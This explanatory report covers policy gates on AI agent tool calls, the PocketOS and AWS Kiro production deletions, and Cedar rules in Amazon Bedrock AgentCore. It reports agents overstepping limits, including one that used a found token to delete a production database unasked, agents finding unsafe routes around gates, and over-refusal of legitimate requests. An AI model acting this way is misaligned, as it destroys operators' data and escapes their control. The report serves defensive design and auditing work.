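# Policy checks on AI agent actions in cloud, network, firmware and industrial control systems, and how to audit them

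## How an AI agent's action is checked and recorded

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, with some freedom to choose its own steps. Companies now give agents tools that can delete cloud storage, rewrite router settings, install software on devices in the field or propose commands for power equipment. Mistakes with these tools can do serious damage. For example, a coding agent deleted the production data of the software company PocketOS.

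A gate is any check that must return a decision before an action takes effect. Operating systems have used gates for decades, running one each time a program tries to open a file. An agent is less predictable than most programs because the same instruction can lead the same model to different actions on different runs. Nobody can tell from the code what an agent will request, so a gate has to check each action.

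### The path of one tool call

Suppose a company asks an agent to lower its cloud bill, and the agent finds a storage volume that no server seems to use. The model produces only text, so it cannot delete the volume directly. To request the deletion, it outputs a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters. Here the function would be something like "delete volume", and the parameter the volume's identifier.

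In April 2026, Microsoft described how a tool call works in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent software, or client, fetches a list of tools with their descriptions and parameter formats. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the request as a standard message to the tool server, which executes it. The protocol has no built-in step that checks whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this time.

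A gated path adds an enforcement point and a policy engine. The enforcement point holds the request until a decision arrives, then applies that decision. The policy engine is software that checks the request against written rules and returns allow or deny. Both come from ordinary access control. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them, along with a "policy information point", which supplies the facts that the rules need. For the storage volume, those facts might include who owns it and whether it carries a production label.

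```
model --> agent software --> ENFORCEMENT POINT --> target system
                                 |      ^               |
                         request |      | decision      |
                                 v      |               v
                              POLICY ENGINE        effect record
                                    |
                                    v
                             decision record
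```

If the policy engine allows the request, the enforcement point releases it and the target system (here, the cloud provider) deletes the volume. Two records should then exist. The decision record is a log entry with the agent's request, the policy version the engine applied and the engine's decision. Uchibeke's version includes the agent, tool, parameters, decision, timestamp and a digital signature. The effect record is an independent account of what changed, kept by the cloud provider, the network device or the plant.

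The gateway algorithm in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) writes one log entry after the policy evaluation and a second after the tool has run. If the system crashes between the two, the first entry still shows what the gate allowed. The second entry records what the tool returned to the gateway, but a tool can report success for a change that was only partly made, so an auditor who wants to know whether a volume was deleted has to check the provider's records. Some systems link their log entries in a hash chain, which makes later alteration detectable.

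### Allow, deny and escalation

Besides allowing or denying a request, many gates can escalate it to a human or to a separately certified controller. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working version in which the gate returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call suspends the agent completely while a reviewer looks at the tool name, the full arguments and the warning signs that the gate found. The software checks for an answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. Uchibeke, whose company APort Technologies develops a similar system, also specifies an escalate decision, but the reference implementation does not yet carry it out.

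Designers also have to choose what happens after a denial. *Sapien* (2026) returns the denial to the agent so that it can correct itself, because sending blocked calls to the user shifts the work of enforcement onto the user. This spares people from handling routine denials, but the agent will then try something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and singles out one in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and the review gives seven of its nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty. Still, the result is a reason to count finished tasks as well as blocked calls when judging a gate.

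Under default deny, a gate refuses any request that no rule allows. If nobody has written a rule about deleting volumes, the agent cannot delete volumes. A gate fails closed if it blocks the action when it breaks or cannot decide. A system with default-deny rules can easily fail open instead, for instance if the client skips the check whenever the policy engine takes too long to reply. Uchibeke's specification requires both default deny and failing closed. The gate must deny a request if the capability is unknown, the policy is missing or the authorisation service is unavailable. During development, operators can set the gate to fail open when the service is unavailable, and the audit log records that they did so.

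Refusing an action is nearly always safe in a cloud account, since a storage volume that isn't deleted today can be deleted tomorrow, but this is less true in an industrial plant. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) advises controlling access strictly without letting the controls "hamper or interfere with human-machine interaction", because people may need to respond to an emergency at once. A gate that fails closed in front of an agent is reasonable in a plant only if human operators have another way to issue the same command.

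### Why a prompt is advice and a gate is enforcement

The company could have skipped all this and written "never delete a production volume" in the agent's prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, is clear about the difference. Instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do. Permission rules, which the surrounding software applies, determine what it can do. (Claude Code evaluates its deny rules first, then the rules that ask the user, then the allow rules, so that a denial always wins.)

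Putting a policy in an agent's prompt greatly reduces violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a policy. When the model had not seen the policy, violating calls ran in more than 98% of episodes. With the policy in the prompt, this fell to 13–15%, though the model also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. One failure in seven on these requests is still far too many for a tool that can destroy data. In an internal Microsoft test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, an agent with only prompt instructions had a violation rate of 26.67%.

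*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares an agent that had only the prompt with the same agent behind a gate, using a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written company policy. Among calls that changed a record, violations fell from 234 of 353 (66.3%) to 3 of 116 (2.6%) in the airline setting and from 188 of 611 (30.8%) to 40 of 582 (6.9%) in retail. The gated airline agent attempted only a third as many changes, but its task success did not fall.

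The position of the gate also matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested two ways to enforce a rule that verification must precede any write. The first divided the work into phases and restricted the tools available in each. The rate of unauthorised writes was 4.4%, no better than the 4.3% for an agent without this structure, and the success rate dropped to 0.20. The second applied the rule to the tool call itself. None of 467 write calls ran before verification, and the success rate was 0.49, compared with 0.46 without a gate.

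These tests all used customer-service agents or simulated business software, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would break a rule on a power grid. The mechanism transfers better than the percentages, because a rule on the tool call applies regardless of what the model has concluded, provided that every call passes through the gate. That condition may not be met. Yuan and colleagues, for example, state that their system does not cover calls made outside the client software they instrument.

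A policy check can be unpredictable even when it runs outside the agent. Shang and colleagues trained a second language model as a guard, and about 8% of attacks still got through. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a check should be deterministic, always giving the same decision for the same inputs. Its strongest reason is that an auditor who has the request, the policy and the state at that moment can then rerun the check and see whether the recorded decision was right.

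Determinism also has a drawback, because the gate enforces bad rules as consistently as good ones. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policy into rules, and the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. As a result, no conversation could proceed. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules in the airline setting and 13% in retail.

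### Four questions a gate can answer

"The action passed a policy check" can mean very different things, depending on which question the check was built to answer.

The easiest check to run is whether the request is well formed, meaning that the tool exists, the required arguments are present and the identifier is of the right type. This check catches only malformed calls, so a well-formed request to delete the wrong volume would still pass.

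The authorisation step then decides whether the requester may take the action. Traditional access control mostly determines who may reach which data. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue that agents also need "action control", which applies at the moment of action and covers what an agent may do with its tools. A list of permitted tools is not enough. Half of the test episodes that Shang and colleagues built break the policy, and every violation uses a permitted tool, such as a transfer tool that the policy allows only up to $500. What breaks the policy is the call's arguments, the resource it touches or the state of the system.

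The third question is what the action would do to the system in its present state. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate reads the live database before each change and tests, for example, whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. It then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. In infrastructure, the rule is often an invariant, a condition that must hold after every change, such as "no line carries more than its rating". To test an invariant, the gate must predict the action's result, which requires a model of the system and accurate data about it. This check is the hardest of the four to build, but a gate that omits it can approve a disastrous action that passes the other three. Uchibeke lists authorised actions with unintended side effects among the risks that the specification does not defend against. Even a good check of this kind usually looks at one action at a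 time. Microsoft says that its governance toolkit does not yet connect individually allowed calls that together do harm, and Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees of runtime checks in general cover only single steps or short horizons.

The last question is whether a responsible person has approved the action. A reviewer can know things that no rule contains, such as that the finance team needs that volume on Friday. But approval cannot replace the third question, because a reviewer who sees only a tool name and an identifier has no more information about the consequences than the gate has.

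The answers can differ, as in the storage volume example. The request is well formed, the agent's credentials permit deletion, and a tired reviewer approves it. If the volume held the only copy of the customer database, only a check on the state of the system would have caught the mistake.

### Four kinds of target

How much each question matters depends on what the tool call changes. Cloud resources are the servers, databases and storage that a company rents and controls through a provider's software interface. Network configuration determines where routers, switches and firewalls send traffic and what they block. NIST describes firmware as software that controls a device's hardware at a low level and stays in memory when the power is off.

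Operational commands are instructions to physical equipment, such as to open a valve or a circuit breaker. They are used in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to a stored program. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from scattered sites into a control centre and sends commands back to those sites.

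| Target | How fast harm appears | Can operators undo the change? | Does safety depend on the current physical state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud resources | Seconds | Usually for settings; for deleted data, only from a surviving backup | Rarely; the state of data and services matters more |
| Network configuration | Seconds to minutes, as devices apply the change | Usually, by restoring the old configuration, if engineers can still reach the devices | Slightly, for example on which links are working |
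| Firmware | At the next restart, or much later for a rare fault | Sometimes; a device that no longer starts may need a visit or a replacement | Partly, for example on battery charge or on what the device is doing |
| Operational commands | Milliseconds to minutes | The command often; damage, spills and injuries often not | Yes: the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next |

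These are typical cases and individual systems vary, but the contrast between the first and last rows is well documented. NIST notes that rebooting, a common fix in office systems, may be unacceptable in OT, that operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and that components can be in remote places and stay in service for 10 to 15 years.

Timing constrains any gate in front of physical equipment. NIST gives control loop cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a policy decision, and Yuan and colleagues measured 8.3 milliseconds. Both delays are trivial compared with a language model's response time, but either could be too long inside a fast control loop. A gate therefore fits best at the supervisory level, where an agent might propose a new target value that a PLC then maintains by itself. Data at that level can be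 stale, however. In NIST's example, a SCADA control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds, so a gate that relies on those readings may check a command against conditions that are a minute old. If a reviewer then has five minutes to answer, the plant's state may have changed by the time the approved command arrives.

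## Two production cloud deletions by coding agents

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Four months earlier, Amazon Web Services (AWS) Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, went down while one of Amazon's own coding agents was at work. After both incidents, people argued about whether to blame the agent or ordinary access control. The PocketOS case is better documented publicly because the customer and the cloud provider each published a detailed account.

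### PocketOS: one API call

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that on Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

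To do this the agent needed a token, a secret string that shows an API who is making a request. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Nothing in the request indicated whether the volume belonged to staging or production. The volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it, apparently along with its backups, in nine seconds.

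The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but the next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data.

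Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. It confirms that the request came with a valid token, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that the API deleted the volume at once with no way to undo it. It also repeats that the agent found the token on the user's machine while fixing something unrelated. Railway's own records would not show that, so this detail presumably comes from Crane. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the agent's later explanation therefore rest on Crane's word. Cursor and Anthropic could have confirmed some of it, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

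Railway recovered the data, as Crane posted on 27 April. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery was apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but this may describe the position before 27 April. Crane's message is better evidence because he had no reason to flatter Railway.

The two accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded through Railway's records and made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

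### AWS Cost Explorer: two accounts of one outage

The Financial Times first reported the Amazon incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its report. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. Several employees described a second incident with another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

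In its public reply, Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes the setting.

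These accounts can be reconciled, since an engineer could have had too many permissions and Kiro could have used them to delete the environment. The dispute over the second incident is partly about wording. Amazon says the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" is entirely false. But GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* (2026) points out that the Financial Times had already reported Amazon's position that a second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. AWS then told GeekWire that this event took place elsewhere within Amazon, according to flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a blog post that is very critical of the company. So there probably was a second incident, but outside AWS.

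Important facts about the outage are not public. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon never released its internal report, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* notes. Amazon's statement calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. It also neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted a production environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has published what Kiro's task was, what the environment contained, which permissions the role carried or whether Kiro asked for authorisation before the deletion. If Kiro asked and an engineer agreed, the human approval check failed, but if an engineer had disabled authorisation requests, there was no such check.

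### Five controls that might have helped

The table gives a judgement on each control, with the confidence that the published evidence supports.

| Control | PocketOS: was it in place? | PocketOS: likely effect | Cost Explorer: was it in place? | Cost Explorer: likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly scoped credentials | No; the token covered the whole account | A token for domain changes only would have stopped the deletion (high confidence) | No, according to Amazon | Would probably have stopped it (moderate; Amazon has not published the role) |
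| Delayed or confirmed deletion | In the dashboard, but not in the API | A delay would have limited the damage (high); a human confirmation would probably have stopped the deletion (moderate) | Delay unknown; Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but nobody has said whether it asked here | A delay might have shortened the outage; a confirmation might have prevented it (low) |
| Environment check | No | Would have stopped the deletion if Railway's records tied the volume to production (moderate to high) | Unknown | Perhaps none, if the engineers meant Kiro to work in production (low) |
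| Approval by a second person | No | Would have stopped the deletion if the reviewer knew what the volume held (moderate) | No, according to the Financial Times | Would probably have stopped it (moderate) |
| Backups held separately | Yes, at Railway, but Crane did not know | Could not stop the deletion; probably limited the damage, since the data came back (moderate to high) | Unknown | Could not stop it; might have shortened the outage (low) |

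Crane complains that every Railway token effectively gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, and lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project. Customers can restrict a project token to one environment. The customer in this case had the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens made this the easiest choice.

But these tokens differ in where they work, and Crane also needed to limit what his token could do. He wanted to manage domains for his company's services, presumably including the live ones. A token restricted to the production environment would have let him do that, but it might also have been able to delete the production volume. One restricted to staging would have protected the database but might have been useless for the domains. To manage the domains without risking the database, he needed a token that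 could only change domains. The only fine-grained permissions Abdelwahab mentions are for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but Crane seems to be right that none of the ordinary ones fitted his task.

The token was also long-lived and sat in a file the agent could read. Railway now points customers to an agent connection that covers only the projects the user chooses, uses short-lived tokens and stores none of them on disk. This would leave no stray token for an agent to find, even if token permissions stayed too broad.

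The two explanations of Kiro's permissions call for different fixes. If the engineer's role was broader than Amazon intended, Amazon can narrow the role. But if agents always inherit the permissions of the person running them, even a correctly configured role is a risk whenever that person's job includes deleting production resources. The fix in that case is to give the agent its own identity with fewer permissions.

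Under delayed deletion, the provider marks a volume as deleted but keeps the data for a fixed period. Railway already kept the data for 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume in its dashboard, but its API, which scripts and agents use, skipped the delay.

Railway had evidence of this gap before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, another customer used the same API call to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the one with the production data. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

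Delaying deletion protects the data but may not keep the service running, because an application can lose its database as soon as the provider marks the volume as deleted. Customers also have to know, before an emergency, how to restore the volume. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer reattached a volume during the grace period and still could not reach the data. The volume held only development data, and the customer may have followed the wrong procedure.

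Requiring confirmation could have prevented the deletion altogether, provided the agent could not supply it. An agent can type "DELETE" into a request as easily as a person can, so Crane wants approval to come through a separate channel such as email or SMS. Prisma's database tool blocks the most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a human consents. This depends on recognising agents, and Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script. Without a way to distinguish them, Railway would have to require confirmation from every caller, which would break scripts that delete volumes for good reasons. A delay is much easier to add to an existing API because callers don't have to do anything differently.

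**An environment check** could have looked up the volume, found that it belonged to production and refused the request because the task concerned staging. The rule is simple to write in a policy engine, but the check must get the volume's environment and the agent's assigned environment from outside the request. Based on the agent's later explanation, staging and production may have shared a volume identifier. If they did, the check would have to find every environment the deletion affects, because a single "staging" label would have let the request through.

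The same rule may not have helped at Amazon. The engineers reportedly let Kiro fix a problem in a production service, so a ban on touching production would have blocked the repair along with the deletion. A rule against deleting an environment that customers are using would have suited this case better.

Amazon says it has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This could mean that a colleague reviews each change or only that a colleague approves an engineer's access to production. A colleague reviewing each change would have seen the plan to delete the environment and could have objected. If the colleague only approved access, Kiro could still have made the same choice afterwards. At PocketOS, a review would have helped only if the reviewer saw more than the volume identifier in the request.

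**Separate backups.** Railway's offsite copies are the most likely reason PocketOS got its data back, but they were little help during the first weekend because Crane did not know they existed. The customer who deleted a volume on 13 April asked whether any backup survived on Railway's infrastructure, and the employee who replied did not offer one. Within two weeks, two customers had made the same API call with very different outcomes. A company that needs its data should keep its own copy with a different provider or account, using credentials that the agent cannot reach.

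### Could a person have done the same?

At PocketOS, a person with the same token could have deleted the volume. The customer in the 13 April case appears to have done that, since the support post is in the first person and mentions no agent. That is good evidence for the access-control explanation, because the API was dangerous whether a person or an agent called it.

A person, though, would have been less likely to cause the PocketOS deletion. The customer on 13 April was trying to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas the PocketOS agent had a credential problem in staging, and neither its task nor its user called for any deletion. Few employees in that position would search unrelated files for a token and then use it to destroy storage without asking anyone. Crane thought of the token as a way to manage domains, so he would not have thought to delete a volume with it. Excess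 permissions can sit unused for years because people don't know they have them. An agent that tries whatever credential it finds is much more likely to discover what the credential can do.

The agent's initiative explains the deletion better than its speed does. Railway would have carried out a person's request just as quickly, and nobody could have stopped it once it was sent. But a slower worker has more time before sending a request to reconsider or mention the plan to a colleague. Abdelwahab adds that agents take more turns than people and tend to keep going after a mistake, but gives no figures. If agents do make more calls, they will cause more accidents even at the same error rate per call.

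Amazon is also right that anyone with the engineer's permissions could have deleted the Cost Explorer environment. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* accepts this but argues that a human developer would have had to justify the choice to a colleague. This objection is weak if the Financial Times is right that the engineers needed no second approval. Amazon added safeguards afterwards, including peer review, which The Decoder finds telling because Amazon attributes the event to user error. But peer review is a normal response to user error, so the new rule does not show which explanation is true.

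Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. To test the claim, the company would have to compare the rate of harmful changes with and without agents, among engineers who do similar work with similar permissions.

The argument returned in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail website. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference later disappeared. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, in which an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person carried out the action, a gate that checks only agents' tool calls would have missed it, but a gate at the target system that checks every caller would have caught it.

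That is a reason to fix access control first, whichever side is right about the agents. A better model might have left the PocketOS volume alone, but the token would still have been in the file, where another agent or a careless employee could use it. The agent's judgement still affects how urgent the repair is, because an agent can make a remote risk likely.

### What the agent's "confession" can prove

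After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In the reply he published, the agent quotes an instruction never to guess and says that it guessed anyway. It says it assumed, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It also admits to breaking every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* recommends skepticism about details that come from the chatbot.

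The caution is justified because nothing guarantees that the reasons a language model gives are the ones that produced the deletion. The model answers a question about its reasons by generating new text from the conversation so far. The conversation would normally include its instructions, its tool calls and the user's question, so the model can describe the session accurately. Crane also does not quote his question, and an angry one would make an apology more likely.

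Some of the reply can be checked against the session log, which would show whether anyone asked for a deletion, whether the agent opened Railway's documentation and whether it looked up the volume before deleting it. Crane says that the rules the reply quotes match Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules. But the reply seems to overstate how clearly the agent broke them. The one safety rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is surely against the spirit of that rule, but it is not a git command.

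The claim that the agent "guessed" is much harder to check. If the agent wrote before the call that the volume belonged to staging, that passage would be better evidence than its later explanation, because it would predate both the damage and the question. It still wouldn't prove that the belief caused the deletion. Crane's post reproduces the explanation and the API request but not the session log, so outsiders can't look for such a passage.

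The Kiro story has a similar weakness. The phrase "delete and recreate the environment" came from unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether they were quoting Kiro's output at the time, a later explanation or the internal report. To establish what happened, an investigator would need the commands Kiro issued and AWS's record of the deleted resources.

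## A policy engine in front of cloud tools: Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Railway's API required only a valid token to delete PocketOS's volume. Cloud companies now sell products that add a policy check before an agent's action is carried out. AWS made this feature generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026 as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

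An agent on AgentCore reaches its tools through a gateway, a server that receives tool calls and forwards them. Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway enforces the engine's rules on those calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that AWS enforces the rules there because it treats the model as untrusted and keeps the rules where the model can't change them. Developers could instead write the rules into each tool, but an auditor would then have to read every tool's code to find out what the agent may do.

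### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation rules. As AWS's *Schema constraints* sets out, a request in AgentCore has these parts:

- the principal, which is the user or program making the request, as identified by its credentials
- the action, which is the tool that the agent wants to call
- the resource, which is always the gateway
- the context, which holds the arguments of the call

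When an agent asks to delete a storage volume, AgentCore treats the volume's identifier as just another argument. The volume is not the resource, although most engineers would expect it to be.

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. It denies every other request, including those that match no policy. The order of the policies makes no difference, and adding a permit policy can't override a forbid policy.

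An overly broad permit policy can still undo the default deny. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company's agent. One policy permits every authenticated user to call every tool, and a second forbids policyholders from calling the tool that summarises claims. These policies do what the company wants today, but if a developer later adds a tool to the gateway, every authenticated user can call it until someone writes a policy to forbid it. For tools that can delete things, it is safer to permit each tool separately.

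Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, and a policy can't read a database or call another service. These restrictions make evaluation fast and allow software to prove facts about a set of policies. They also limit Cedar to the data that arrives with the request. If a rule depends on anything else, the customer has to write an interceptor, a small program that the gateway runs before Cedar. The interceptor can look up the missing fact and add it to the arguments.

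### Policies written in English

Administrators who don't know Cedar can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it. Software then checks the translation in two stages. The first stage rejects any policy that mentions a tool or argument missing from the schema, a list of tools and argument types that AgentCore generates from the tools' descriptions. In the second stage, Cedar Analysis converts the policy into a mathematical formula and searches it for logical errors. It can prove, for example, that a permit for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum" will never allow anything, or that a permit for orders of either at least 100 items or fewer than 100 will allow everything.

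Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone edits the exception so that it applies only to orders above 200 items. The new version permits more than the old one, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now goes through. A reviewer who sees only the edited line could easily mistake the extra condition for a tightening.

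According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, schema checks always run when someone adds a policy directly, but customers can turn off the analysis that looks for policies that are too broad, too narrow or without effect.

Neither stage can verify that a policy expresses what its author wanted. AWS says so in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a guide to translating English into Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AWS introduced in August 2026. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but gives a policy that tests whether the amount is below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Both stages would accept this policy because it refers to real fields and its condition is neither impossible nor always true.

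Units are another source of error. If a translated rule limits refunds to 2500 and the refund tool counts in cents, the limit is $25. Some rules can't be translated at all. Dogwood has no way to test the day of the week, so an operations team could not directly write "no deletions at weekends". AWS reports that the checking loop makes translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. Someone who understands the original rule still has to read the translated rule.

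### Trying a policy without enforcing it

AgentCore lets a team test a policy on live traffic first. In LOG_ONLY mode, which AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes, the engine evaluates the policy and records the result without acting on it. A team can set this mode for one policy and leave the rest in force. It can also set it for the whole engine, in which case the gateway blocks nothing, even if individual policies are marked as active. An auditor who finds a "deny" in the log therefore has to find out which mode the gateway was in, because the action may have gone ahead anyway. (Whether the log itself is intact is a separate matter.)

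The engine counts the requests for which the new policy would have changed the decision. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. This is a sensible test for false alarms, but it reveals little about whether the policy will catch a rare mistake. If nobody tries to delete a production volume during a two-week trial, the count will be zero whether the rule meant to protect those volumes works or matches nothing. The team should also send some artificial requests that the policy ought to deny.

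### A policy that allows only staging deletions

Suppose a company has a deployment agent that creates and removes test systems. The company wants the agent to delete staging volumes and no others. The agent's tool, `delete_volume`, takes an identifier such as `vol-202`, which doesn't show what the volume is for. The company therefore adds an optional `environment` argument to the tool, so that the field exists in the schema, and writes an interceptor that fills it in from the company's inventory of cloud resources. The policy could then be:

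```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Storage___delete_volume",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "deployment-agent" &&
  context.input has environment &&
  context.input.environment == "staging"
};
```

The tags are claims in the caller's login token. The `has` test checks that the field exists before the next line reads it. Without that test, a missing field would cause an error, and Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. Skipping a permit is harmless, but skipping a forbid can let a request through. (Cedar's validator normally catches this omission.)

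In this example, the engine has only this policy, and the agent asks to delete three volumes. The third, `vol-303`, holds production data, and the table shows it both with no label and with the wrong one.

| Volume | What it holds | Label in the inventory | Does the permit match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `vol-101` | Staging data | staging | Yes | Allow |
| `vol-202` | Production data | production | No | Deny |
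| `vol-303`, unlabelled | Production data | none | No | Deny |
| `vol-303`, mislabelled | Production data | staging | Yes | Allow |

The engine works correctly in the last row. It receives the same label as for `vol-101` and returns the same decision, so the company loses its data. Cedar Analysis couldn't have helped, because the policy is what the company intended.

The result would be the same if the agent filled in the label itself. If it misidentified `vol-202` as a staging volume, it would send "staging" along with the identifier, and the engine would allow the deletion. AWS distinguishes claims in the login token, which the model can't alter, from tool arguments, which the model writes, and says that policies can safely restrict those arguments. This is true of a refund amount, because the tool pays out the same amount that the engine checked, but not of an environment label, because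 the tool uses only the identifier to select the volume it deletes.

So the interceptor must overwrite any label the agent sends, and remove the label field if the inventory has no entry for the volume. Otherwise, the agent's guess would stay in place for unlabelled volumes. The agent must also be unable to edit the inventory, because it could then choose the label itself.

The company could instead have written a broad permit for deletions and a forbid for anything labelled "production". This version gives the same answers for `vol-101` and `vol-202`, but the engine would allow the deletion of the unlabelled `vol-303`, which matches only the permit. AWS's insurance example has the same weakness because its interceptor assigns "UNKNOWN" to any user whose location it can't find, and a policy that forbids access only to users in the EU would let that user through.

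### Checking a whole plan

Other engines can make the same decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose, open-source policy engine with its own language, Rego. It accepts any structured document as input and can store reference data alongside its rules, so a team could load a copy of the inventory and do without an interceptor. Rego can express more than Cedar, but that makes it harder to prove properties of a set of rules. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit is a library that developers build into the agent's software, and it accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or a simpler format.

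AWS puts Cedar evaluation at under 1 millisecond, Microsoft claims its engine makes 99% of decisions in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and OPA's documentation mentions a budget of about 1 millisecond for uses where speed matters. These are the makers' own figures, and they cover only rule evaluation. Looking up a label takes extra time, and AWS lists an interceptor's start-up and running time separately.

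OPA is a popular choice for checking infrastructure plans. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud resources, reads files that describe the resources a company wants. Its `plan` command compares those files with the existing resources and lists every resource it would create, change or destroy. The `apply` command then makes the changes. Terraform can export the plan as structured data, so OPA can check it before `apply` runs. A rule might reject any plan that destroys a production database or more than five resources of any kind.

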